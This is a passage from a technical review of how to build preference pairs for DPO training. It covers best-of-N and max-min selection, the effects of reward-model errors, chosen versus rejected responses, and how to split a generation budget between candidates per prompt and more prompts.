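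The table does not include max-min selection, so it doesn't test the claim about trusting the scorer. A closer test varied $\beta$ and found that $\beta = 0.5$ beat $\beta = 0$, which is the top-$k$ rule. But the reward model used in training also scored this comparison, and it would miss its own errors. The eight highest-scoring candidates are also close in quality, so the top-$k$ rule may have done worse only because its pairs were hard to tell apart.

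Huang and colleagues object to this kind of sampling because the target policy can itself over-optimize at any value of $\beta$, and because sampling from it accurately can take about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ draws per prompt. With rewards between 0 and 5 and $\beta = 0.5$, that is about 22,000 draws, so RSO with 64 draws only approximates its target.

### A variant that selects pairs

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, apply a similar rule to pairs instead of single responses. If $\Delta$ is the reward difference within a pair and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest difference for that prompt, they accept the pair with probability

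$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta - \Delta_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

This rule always accepts the max-min pair, so it stays closer to max-min selection than RSO does. With $\beta = 0.5$, it accepts C over B 100% of the time and A over B 25% of the time. If the top score is wrong, the max-min pair includes the wrongly scored response, so Ada-RS is a weak defence against scoring errors.

One method trains a shopping assistant to reason less on easy requests. The reward is 1 for a correct tool call and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for each sentence of reasoning. The penalty grows with the share of candidates that solved the request. Training with DPO alone on pairs with large reward differences gave 63.8% accuracy, and the model still reasoned on every request. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response increased accuracy to 89.2%, and the model reasoned on only 6%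 of requests. Selecting pairs by reward difference was therefore not enough by itself, though the result comes from one model and one synthetic shopping dataset.

### Length filters and multiple scorers

If a scorer is known to overrate long answers, a developer can discard candidates above a length limit or keep only pairs of similar length. This addresses only the errors caused by length. If a filter removes half of the flawed 1% of candidates because they are too long, the chance that the pool contains a flawed candidate falls from 28% to 15% at N = 32, but only from 87% to 63% at N = 200. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse. That correction changes the loss, not the candidate pool, so the result is only indirect evidence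 about filters.

An ensemble of several scorers can reduce errors that the developer hasn't identified. Averaging their scores reduces independent noise. With four scorers whose errors each vary as much as true quality, averaging raises the fraction of the score increase that reflects real quality from one half to four fifths. At N = 32, this raises the selected response's expected quality from 1.46 to 1.85 standard deviations above average. For rare flaws, using each candidate's lowest score is safer for picking the chosen response, because one scorer's mistake can't push a bad candidate to the top. Using each candidate's highest score gives the same protection when picking the rejected response.

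Neither method helps if all the scorers share a flaw, which is likely if they learned from the same comparisons. Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles reduce over-optimization. The title of the Eisenstein paper adds that ensembles "do not eliminate" it.

A developer can also measure the problem before training. Khalaf and colleagues choose N by comparing the scorer with a more trusted judge on a sample of responses. A developer could do the same for pairs by having the judge grade the chosen and rejected responses separately at several values of N. If the judge's grades for the chosen responses fall as N grows while the scorer's scores for them rise, the pool is too large for that scorer.

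## How training uses the chosen and the rejected response

The training loss also affects what a model learns from a pair. DPO only compares the two responses, so a better chosen response might help as much as a worse rejected one. Some experiments support this, but in others the chosen response mattered far more.

### The policy that DPO aims for

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss. They assume that each pair consists of independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ for chosen responses and $\pi_l$ for rejected ones. The result is

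$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

To see why, take a pair that contains responses $a$ and $b$. Under the assumption, the probability that $a$ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right)$$

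DPO models the same probability as $\sigma(\beta[h(a)-h(b)])$. The two probabilities are equal for every pair if $\beta h(y)$ equals $\log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y))$ plus a constant, which gives the formula. A response gains probability if it appears more often as chosen than as rejected, and a small $\beta$ makes the change larger.

Pan and colleagues don't apply the formula to best-of-N and worst-of-N, but this takes only one more step. If no two responses share a score, the best of N has density $NF^{N-1}$ relative to the policy and the worst has density $N(1-F)^{N-1}$, where $F$ is the response's percentile. The optimum becomes

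$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{F}{1-F}\right)^{(N-1)/\beta}$$

With N = 5 and $\beta = 0.01$, the value Xiao and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the exponent is 400. The probability of a response at the 60th percentile, relative to that of a median response, would then increase by a factor of about $10^{70}$. Even with N = 2, the factor would be about $10^{17}$. In both cases, nearly all the probability would go to the highest-scoring responses.

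Real max-min pairs are even more extreme because both responses come from the same pool and are not independent. The chosen response always has the higher score, so the loss keeps falling as the policy separates the two further. The loss therefore has no finite optimum at any N.

The ideal result of training therefore hardly depends on N, so it cannot explain why gains stop as N grows. The cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as the limited number of pairs, the short training, or the need to generalise to new prompts.

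### What the first training steps reinforce

At the start of training, the loss has the same slope for every pair. Its direct effect on a response therefore depends only on how often that response is chosen and how often it is rejected. Relative to how often the policy writes it, the difference under max-min selection is

$$N\big[F^{N-1}-(1-F)^{N-1}\big]$$

| Percentile of the response | N = 5 | N = 32 | N = 200 |
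|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 1.6 | 0.004 | Almost 0 |
| 90th | 3.3 | 1.2 | Almost 0 |
| 99th | 4.8 | 23 | 27 |
| 99.9th | 5.0 | 31 | 164 |

Responses at the bottom of the ranking get the same values with a minus sign. With five candidates, training directly favours a response that beats three quarters of the policy's output. With 32 candidates, it hardly favours such a response directly, and with 200, it directly affects only responses that the policy rarely writes. Ordinary good answers then improve only if they share features with the exceptional ones.

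This could be one reason gains stop even though the chosen responses keep getting better. But the calculation treats each response separately, and in a real network a change to one response also changes similar ones.

### Evidence that the chosen response matters more

In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, the five ranked responses to each prompt came from existing datasets and from Mistral models. The policy, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% before preference training.

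| Rank of the response | Average reward | Win rate when chosen over the worst | Win rate when rejected against the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | −0.93 | 36.5% | – |
| Second | −3.22 | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Third | −4.18 | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| Fourth | −4.90 | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Worst | −8.54 | – | 36.5% |

The rejected responses covered a wider range of rewards than the chosen ones, but changing them affected the win rate much less. Per point of reward, changing the chosen response had about five times as much effect.

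A second experiment kept the chosen responses the same and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the average reward gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. With a different set of chosen responses, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. These gains of 1.4 and 0.8 points are much smaller than the 7.1 and 8.7 points Pan and colleagues gained from better chosen responses at a similar reward gap.

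However, average reward doesn't fully describe the chosen responses. In the second experiment, the two sets differed by only 0.58 points of average reward, but the set with the higher average won by more than two points even when its gap was much smaller. The sets may also have differed in style or in which models wrote them.

Pan and colleagues also show that DPO nearly reduces to supervised fine-tuning when the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones. If $\beta$ is small, the loss has almost the same slope for every pair. Lowering the probability of random samples from the policy then has no effect on average, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. This leaves imitation of the chosen responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

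In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6% and fine-tuning on the chosen responses scored 35.8%. The result doesn't apply to max-min selection, where the rejected response is the worst of N rather than a random sample, so the effects of lowering its probability don't cancel.

### Evidence that the margin matters more

Kim and colleagues reached a different conclusion in experiments with a verifier. They compared six kinds of pair from five-condition prompts, using datasets of equal size, as shown in the table. Before training, the policy scored 71.7% and 14.2% on the two tests.

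| Conditions met, chosen against rejected | Margin | IFEval | Five-condition test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 1 | 3 | 76.6% | 19.4% |
| 5 against 2 | 3 | 76.3% | 19.5% |
| 4 against 2 | 2 | 74.6% | 18.0% |
| 5 against 3 | 2 | 74.1% | 17.3% |
| 4 against 3 | 1 | 72.8% | 16.7% |
| 5 against 4 | 1 | 72.4% | 16.3% |

Pairs with the same margin gave nearly the same score, whether or not the chosen response was perfect. With the rejected response fixed, each additional condition met by the chosen response added 1.3 to 1.8 points on IFEval. With the chosen response fixed, each additional condition missed by the rejected response added 1.7 to 2.2 points, so the two responses mattered about equally. Four-condition prompts showed a similar pattern, with IFEval scores of about 79% for a margin of three and 74% for a margin of one.

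A wide margin may help because the pair gives the model more to learn from. In a 4-against-1 pair, the chosen response meets at least three conditions that the rejected one fails. In a 4-against-3 pair, there may be only one such condition among many irrelevant differences.

Replacing some wide-margin pairs with narrower ones can improve results. When Kim and colleagues did this with pairs made using tree search, the IFEval score rose from 78.5% to 80.0% for four-condition prompts but fell from 78.9% to 78.5% for five-condition prompts.

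### Can the two findings both be right?

The experiments differ in who wrote the responses, how far apart the scores were, and which skill the tests measured.

The most important difference between the studies seems to be where the responses came from. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone nearly tripled the win rate of Pan and colleagues' model, so those responses must have been much better than its usual output. Kim and colleagues used the policy's own responses, and fine-tuning on the chosen ones helped much less. In one test on prompts with five conditions, fine-tuning on the chosen responses gave 74.8% on IFEval, while DPO on the pairs gave 79.1%. If the policy can already write the chosen responses, more of the benefit has to come from comparing them with the rejected ones.

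*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on preference pairs can improve a model even when the chosen response is worse than the model's usual output. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. DPO on pairs with three headings in both responses left the average almost unchanged, at 6.1.

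Geng and colleagues found the same pattern, though much weaker, for general quality. When the responses came from models weaker than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning that model on the chosen responses lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. They conclude that the chosen response can be worse than the model's own, but not much worse, and that within this limit the size of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters most.

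This conflicts with Pan and colleagues' view that a model is unlikely to become much better than its chosen responses. Their formula gives exactly the chosen distribution if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, but they trained with $\beta = 0.1$. At that value, pairing the best of five responses with an independent, ordinary response would give an ideal policy whose single responses are as good as the best of 41 from the old policy. In general, if the chosen response is the best of $N$, the ideal policy's single responses are as good as the old policy's best of $1 + (N-1)/\beta$.

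The range of scores probably matters too. In Xiao and colleagues' reward-position experiments, the rejected response mattered mainly when it was nearly as good as the chosen one or was the worst of several hundred. Pan and colleagues mostly used rejected responses between these extremes. In the verifier experiments, pairs with a one-condition margin were closer to the first case, with a rejected response almost as good as the chosen one.

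The choice of test explains less. On UltraFeedback, Pan and colleagues also measured IFEval, where changing the chosen response moved the score by 1.6 points and changing the rejected one by 1.4, which resembles the balance in the verifier experiments. But with prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of human-written conversations, the chosen response again mattered more, moving IFEval by 5.8 points compared with 1.3 for the rejected one. All of these Open Assistant models scored below the starting model on IFEval.

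This account is tentative because no experiment here changes only the source of the responses. The results of Kim and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues are more relevant to rejection sampling, where the policy generates both responses in each pair.

### Best against worst, or best against random

Khaki and colleagues also used the policy's own responses. They made three kinds of training data from the same 16 candidates per prompt, using one set of prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and another from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset. AlpacaEval here is the older version, which measures how often the model beats text-davinci-003. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

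| Training | MT-Bench, Anthropic | AlpacaEval, Anthropic | MT-Bench, WebGPT | AlpacaEval, WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.12 | 60.2% | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the best response | 4.84 | 60.2% | 5.15 | 68.2% |
| DPO, best against random | 5.07 | 70.0% | 5.04 | 69.9% |
| DPO, best against worst | 5.34 | 72.5% | 5.24 | 69.2% |

Pan and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the rejected response matters little. The AlpacaEval results are consistent with this, since the two DPO versions differ by less than the standard error of about 2.6 points. The MT-Bench results are not, since they favoured pairing the best response with the worst on both sets of prompts. However, MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so its evidence is not strong.

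Fine-tuning on only the best response gave inconsistent gains. On AlpacaEval, it added nothing with the Anthropic prompts, while DPO added 10 to 12 points. With the WebGPT prompts, fine-tuning produced most of the gain.

### Does the better response have to be correct?

When a verifier checks only final answers, its labels may carry less information than expected. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues had one 4B model write solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems. They made four datasets by pairing correct and incorrect solutions in every possible combination, then trained an 8B model on each.

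All four datasets raised the model's mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The usual pairs, which prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one, did best, but even pairs with the opposite preference helped. The differences are small, but they suggest that part of the gain doesn't depend on which answer is right. Finding more correct answers with a larger N may therefore add less than the verifier's scores imply.

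In another experiment, Lee and colleagues took all the rejected solutions from the same 3B model and the chosen ones from increasingly capable models. Scores on science and coding tests rose steadily, while scores on mathematics, the subject of the training problems, hardly changed. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model being trained was already too good at mathematics to gain much. Better chosen solutions also widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected solutions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that gap from the effect of the chosen solutions' quality.

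### Responses that never appear in the data

More candidates can also help by adding good responses that a smaller pool would miss. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse how one training step changes the probability of a given response. In their idealised model, the change is proportional to

$$(\text{how often the response appears}) \times (\text{its true win rate} - \text{the win rate the policy implies})$$

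Training raises the probability of a response that wins more often than the policy's implied win rate. It doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the pairs, however good that response is. Pan and colleagues prove the same result about coverage.

Taken literally, this gives no reason to prefer N = 400 to N = 2, because the policy can produce the same responses in both cases and N changes only how often each one gets into a pair. A real dataset also contains just two responses for most prompts, so it lacks almost everything the model will ever write. Training would be nearly useless if it changed only the responses in the data.

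Training works because similar responses share the network's weights. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained on a single pair, the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also rose, while that of unrelated responses hardly changed. The coverage result is therefore more useful when applied to kinds of response than to individual responses. If no pair contains a certain way of solving a problem, DPO does not directly train the model to use it more often.

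The loss also does not control the probabilities of responses outside the data. It depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so halving the probability of every response in the data leaves it unchanged. The freed probability can go to responses that were never scored. The original reinforcement learning objective would include the reward of those responses and penalise the departure from the reference policy.

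### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO can make both responses in a pair less likely, even as the loss falls steadily during training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the drop in the chosen response's log-probability "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning. Catastrophic displacement can occur even after training on one prompt with single-token responses.

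Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Training then lowers the first to 0.2 and the second to 0.001. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, as it would in successful training. But the total probability of all other responses has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, and the loss does not depend on whether those responses are good.

Displacement is common in practice. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), the average log-probability of chosen responses in a test set fell after DPO. Kim, Bai and colleagues found that one step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely, as their theory predicts, but one step on a whole dataset made many chosen responses less likely. They attribute this partly to similarity between responses, since making a rejected response less likely can also make a similar chosen response less likely.

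Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking DPO* that the policy can reduce the loss to zero by making the rejected response impossible, whatever happens to the chosen one. The slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability contains a factor of one over that probability, so it can grow very large as the probability shrinks. The rejected response's slope therefore dominates only once that response has become the less likely of the two, which DPO training tends to bring about.

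This could help explain why the worst of several hundred candidates makes a poor rejected response. The policy rarely generates such text, so suppressing it frees little probability for better answers. This is a guess, because none of these experiments measured displacement at different values of N.

A common remedy adds a term to the loss that raises the probability of the chosen response. Cho and colleagues warn that this term can outweigh the DPO term. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1 on the added term, it pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, which may move the policy far from the reference model.

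Their own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and original values. This limits how much the loss can fall by making the rejected response less likely. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen response keeps at least a fixed fraction of its original probability if the loss falls at every step. Losses that raise the chosen response's probability more directly should benefit more from a better chosen response, so increasing N may affect them differently.

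### A simple model of best-of-K pairs

Kim, Bai and colleagues also analyse how the number of candidates, K, affects learning speed. In their model, a response is a single number, and its reward falls with the squared distance from a target. The policy draws numbers from a normal distribution around its own average. Each pair consists of the best of K candidates and one independent draw, which is closer to best against random than to max-min selection.

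Two quantities measure the strength of the training signal. The average distance between the chosen and rejected responses limits the size of the gradient, and the average squared distance of the best candidate from the policy's average affects the curvature of the loss. Larger values generally make optimisation easier.

Distances here are in units of the policy's standard deviation. For two ordinary draws, the first quantity, their average distance apart, is $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 1.13, and the second is 1. (The paper's gradient bound for ordinary draws uses $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, which appears too small by a factor of two.) If K is very large, the best candidate lies almost exactly on the target. If the target is $\delta$ standard deviations from the policy's average, the second quantity is then $\delta^2$, and the first is about $|\delta|$ for large $\delta$. By both measures, best-of-K pairs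 give a stronger signal than ordinary draws only if the target is more than about one standard deviation away.

The signal therefore stops growing once the pool contains a candidate close to the target. If the target is two standard deviations away, a few dozen candidates will usually include one. As training brings the policy closer to the target, the advantage shrinks and then reverses. Real responses don't have a single target, so these numbers don't predict where a language model's results will level off. But in this simplified model, a plateau can arise even with a perfect scorer and unlimited pairs.

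In an experiment with Tulu, Kim, Bai and colleagues replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the model's own highest-reward samples. The resulting model beat one trained on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons. They then drew new samples from the improved model and trained it again. This second version beat the first in 52.1% of comparisons and the model trained on the original pairs in 58.6%.

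## More candidates per prompt or more prompts

A developer could spend the cost of each extra candidate on another prompt instead. With $P$ prompts and N candidates for each, building the pairs costs

$$\text{cost} = P \times N \times (g + s)$$

where $g$ is the cost of generating one response and $s$ is the cost of scoring it. If a program does the scoring, $s$ is almost zero. If a large language model judges the answers of a small policy, $s$ can exceed $g$. Training adds a cost for each pair, which doesn't depend on N.

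### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose the budget covers 300,000 responses, about what Xiao and colleagues needed for five candidates per prompt. The table divides this budget in six ways and assumes the developer has enough prompts. The last column uses the earlier example, in which 5% of candidates qualify as chosen and 20% as rejected, with at most one pair per prompt.

| N | Prompts | Max-min margin, in standard deviations | Pairs under fixed thresholds |
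|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150,000 | 1.1 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 60,000 | 2.3 | 8,200 |
| 8 | 37,500 | 2.8 | 10,100 |
| 16 | 18,750 | 3.5 | 10,200 |
| 32 | 9,375 | 4.1 | 7,600 |
| 64 | 4,700 | 4.7 | 4,500 |

Under max-min selection, almost every prompt supplies a pair, so when the total number of candidates is fixed, a larger N means fewer pairs with wider margins. Going from 5 to 32 candidates per prompt makes the margin 1.8 times as wide but leaves less than a sixth of the pairs.

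Under fixed thresholds, the number of pairs peaks at about 11 candidates per prompt, even though the yield keeps rising long after that. Beyond the peak, new prompts are a better use of the budget than more candidates for old ones. The peak comes later if good responses are rarer. It disappears if the developer keeps every pair that doesn't reuse a response, as Kim and colleagues did in their verifier experiments. More candidates per prompt then give more pairs, up to 15,000 in this example, but from fewer prompts.

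### Reward models trained on best-of-N pairs

Pukdee and colleagues study how to choose N for a related task, training a reward model on pairs made by best-of-N sampling. In their account, a larger N widens the margins in the learned reward, so the model can make larger errors and still rank responses correctly. But the data then contain comparisons between fewer kinds of responses. They call this lower connectivity, and it makes the errors larger.

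To illustrate both effects, suppose a policy has five equally likely responses to a prompt. The chosen response is the best of N draws, and the rejected one is the worst of N separate draws, which keeps the formulas exact. With unlimited data, the learned reward of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of how often it is chosen to how often it is rejected, plus a constant.

| | N = 2 | N = 8 |
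|---|---|---|
| Learned margin of the second-best response over the middle one | 0.85 | 5.44 |
| Share of pairs that compare these two responses | 9.3% | 0.24% |
| Share of pairs that compare the best with the worst | 15% | 69% |

At N = 2, the second-best response has a 70% chance of beating the middle one under the learned reward. At N = 8, the chance is over 99%, so the correct order is much easier to recover from the same number of comparisons between them. But only about one pair in 400 contains both responses, so a small dataset might not include any such pairs.

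Connectivity falls less if the rejected response is chosen at random. As N grows, the data then approach a set of comparisons between the best response and each of the others, so every response stays linked to the rest. If the rejected response is always the worst one, the data approach a single comparison between the best and the worst.

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the trade-off on artificial data, with 16 items and a small neural network as the true reward. They paired the best of N with a random item. With few pairs, a larger N gave a more accurate reward model. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

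Their theory only partly explains this reversal. Their bound on accuracy implies that a wider margin matters less when pairs are plentiful. But its penalty for poor connectivity also shrinks as pairs are added, so the bound doesn't explain why N = 2 would overtake N = 8.

In a more realistic test, Pukdee and colleagues generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the true reward. They then trained a new reward model on the resulting pairs. It was equally accurate with 2,048 pairs at N = 16 and with 8,192 pairs at N = 2, but the N = 2 dataset required half as many responses (16,384 instead of 32,768). As the number of pairs grew, small N matched the accuracy of large N but did not exceed it. They suggest that connectivity matters less in this test because its comparisons don't cover all kinds of response evenly.

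Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce and a smaller N when generation takes up most of the budget. The advice about scarce labels depends on how people do the labelling. The paper estimates that finding the best of N candidates takes about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons. The 2,048 pairs at N = 16 would therefore need 30,720 human comparisons, while the 8,192 pairs at N = 2 would need 8,192. A larger N saves labelling only if a person can pick out the best candidate almost at a glance, as may be possible with images.

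All these results measure how accurately a reward model ranks responses, not how good a policy becomes after DPO. Reward modeling and DPO use the same kind of loss, but a policy also has to write good responses. Pukdee and colleagues leave the effect on policies as an open question.

### When the labels contain errors

In the UltraFeedback test, the same reward model labelled the pairs and served as the ground truth, so no label could be wrong. Label errors make small N less attractive. With the noisy scorer described earlier, which ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, max-min selection orders about 92% of pairs correctly at N = 5 and over 99% at N = 64.

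In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) had already found that this matters for reward models. They trained an initial reward model on half of a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then used it to pick the best and worst of 64 new summaries for each of the remaining posts, and trained a second reward model on both the human and artificial pairs. The last column of the table shows how often a separate judge preferred the final reward model's top-ranked summary out of 64 to an ordinary one.

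| Training data | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate of its top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| With added pairs from two candidates | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| With added pairs of best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With added pairs of best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Pairs from only two candidates slightly lowered accuracy, which Pace and colleagues attribute to wrong labels. Best-worst pairs raised it by 1.6 points, about as much as adding the same amount of human data. The gain grew with the number of candidates per prompt, and Pace and colleagues saw no sign, up to 64 candidates, that errors in the initial model had started to reverse it.

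They also prove that if the initial model's preference probabilities are never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, then best-worst pairs are correctly labelled with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$ as N goes to infinity. This guarantee assumes that the scorer makes no large error on any response, so it doesn't cover the rare flaws that make large pools dangerous.

The results don't show whether a fixed budget is better spent on more candidates per prompt or more prompts, because the 64-candidate pairs took 32 times as much generation as the two-candidate pairs. Part of the final model's gain may also come from learning to imitate a better kind of model. The initial model compared two summaries directly, which tends to be more accurate than scoring each separately, and its accuracy was 72.5%. The final model scored summaries separately and only matched that figure.

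### Which pairs to label

When people do the labelling, a developer can generate many candidates and pay for labels on only a few pairs. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, work out which pairs to pick if the aim is a good policy after DPO. They measure a policy by the objective from which DPO starts, $J$, which is the average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a large enough number of labels $n$, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

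$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\right)$$

with high probability, where $C$ is a constant. The matrix $I$ describes how strongly each direction of change in the model's parameters affects its output. $\Sigma_D$ describes how much the selected pairs reveal about each direction, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is its inverse in the directions that comparisons can reveal. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is large if the pairs reveal little about a direction that matters. Han and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same trace, so no training method can escape this dependence on the choice of pairs.

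The exact matrices depend on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues therefore calculate them from the reference policy and prove that this works nearly as well if the two policies are close.

In one test of the method, GPT-2-large was trained to write positive film reviews with only 175 labelled pairs. One version of the test generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and selected one pair per prompt. The other generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and selected 175 of the prompts. Both versions achieved a better balance between reward and distance from the reference policy than arbitrary pairs did. The method also improved results for a 2.8B model trained on half of an existing set of 160,800 pairs.

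These experiments don't compare the method with max-min selection. They also matter less when a reward model scores the candidates. Once it has scored them all, it has in effect labelled every pair, so picking fewer pairs saves only training time.

### Evidence from trained policies

A direct test for DPO would keep the total number of responses fixed and vary how they are split between prompts and candidates per prompt. The closest experiment is in *DreamBoothDPO* (2025), which trains image generators to depict a particular subject. It reports a substantially larger improvement with 10 images per prompt than with 4. The paper attributes this to the number of possible pairs, which grows with the square of the number of images per prompt, while computation grows only in proportion to it. Ten images make 45 pairs, and four make 6.

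The number of prompts mattered less than the number of images per prompt. A second round of training closed the gap between 1,000 prompts and 4,000, so the developers settled on 1,000 prompts with 10 images each. But the runs with 10 images per prompt generated 2.5 times as many images as those with 4, so the comparison doesn't hold the budget fixed.

Experience with text suggests the opposite. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling family of language models, reports that enlarging the DPO dataset by repeating prompts with different responses did not reliably help, and that a varied set of unique prompts worked better. A larger N could still help under max-min selection, because it changes the pair chosen for each prompt without repeating prompts.

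Adding more prompts can also stop helping. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, reports that DPO results do not rise steadily with the amount of data, and the developers tune dataset size. Increasing the share of coding prompts even lowered coding scores.

### Which prompts deserve the budget

In their follow-up study on prompt difficulty, Xiao and colleagues found that the choice of prompts can matter more than their number. They again treated prompts with a low average reward as difficult, using 10 responses per prompt to estimate the average. They made pairs from five candidates per prompt and trained two policies, Tulu-3-8B-SFT and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on different subsets of UltraFeedback.

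| Training prompts | Tulu, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4% | 38.8% | 29.2% | 21.2% |
| Random 30% | 33.5% | 34.1% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9% | 40.1% | 31.4% | 23.1% |

Dropping a random 70% of the prompts lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores by only about one point, although Tulu's Arena-Hard score fell by nearly five. Training on just the easiest 30% beat the full set on both benchmarks. For Tulu, training on the hardest quarter gave a score of 24.2%, compared with an average of 29.5% for equal numbers of easier prompts, and adding the hardest quarter to the rest slightly lowered the final score.

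Xiao and colleagues tested different shares of prompts to keep on AlpacaEval 2 and suggest using it to choose the share, which may inflate the gain on that benchmark. Average reward is an uncertain measure of difficulty because reward models learn only from differences between responses to the same prompt, which does not make their scores comparable across prompts. However, GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed with average reward for more than 85% of a sample of prompts.

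The effect of prompt difficulty also depends on the policy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model, scored 34.3% after training on the hardest quarter of prompts and 34.8% on average after training on easier ones. A developer with a strong policy may therefore gain nothing by dropping hard prompts.

Ranking the prompts by difficulty takes ten responses to each of about 61,000 prompts, twice as many as making five-candidate pairs for the whole set. The method therefore saves generation only if the developer can reuse a ranking. That may be possible, since difficulty rankings from two different policies had a correlation of 0.68. Otherwise, the developer can at least use the ten responses as candidates.

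In mathematics, where a program checks the answers, very easy prompts are also a poor choice. In *HS-STaR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured a 3B model's success rate on each problem over 100 attempts. Training with DPO only on problems it solved between 12.5% and 87.5% of the time worked slightly better than training on all of them. Training only on easier or only on harder problems was significantly worse. The difference from chat makes sense because, when a program does the scoring, a problem the policy always solves yields no pair.

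Xiong and colleagues start with three attempts per problem, because measuring difficulty with 100 would use up the budget. If all three are correct and a second model rates the reasoning highly, they treat the problem as easy and stop. They also stop if all three are wrong and the second model rates the reasoning poorly. The remaining problems share what is left of the budget, which averages eight attempts per problem across the full set. If half the problems remain, each gets 10 more attempts, for a total of 13.

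The method uses the second model because three attempts are an unreliable test. A policy that solves a problem 30% of the time would fail all three attempts about a third of the time. In tests with three policies, this method beat the best alternative by an average of 1.4 to 2.2 points across seven mathematics benchmarks over three rounds of training. Xiong and colleagues also use the second model to choose which responses to pair, which may account for some of the gain.

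A developer might avoid even the first three attempts by predicting which problems the policy can solve. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes a test of this in reinforcement learning. At each step, a learned model predicted how likely the policy was to succeed on each of 24 prompts, and training used the 8 with predictions closest to one half. This selection helped two of six models. Picking 8 of the 24 at random gave no such gain on those two, so the improvement came from the choice of prompts.

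Many recipes discard prompts that yield no pair, even though their candidates have already been generated. *Q-Reflector* (2026), a paper on checking whether an action in a graphical interface worked, sampled five responses for each of 880 inputs. It kept up to two pairs per input if the responses included both a correct and an incorrect verdict. This produced 559 pairs, so at least 321 inputs yielded none.

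### How many candidates published recipes use

The usual reference point is the five candidates per prompt that Meng and colleagues used in 2024. Xiao and colleagues call this the conventional strategy. Recent recipes for general chat models use a similar number and rely on filters to remove weak pairs.

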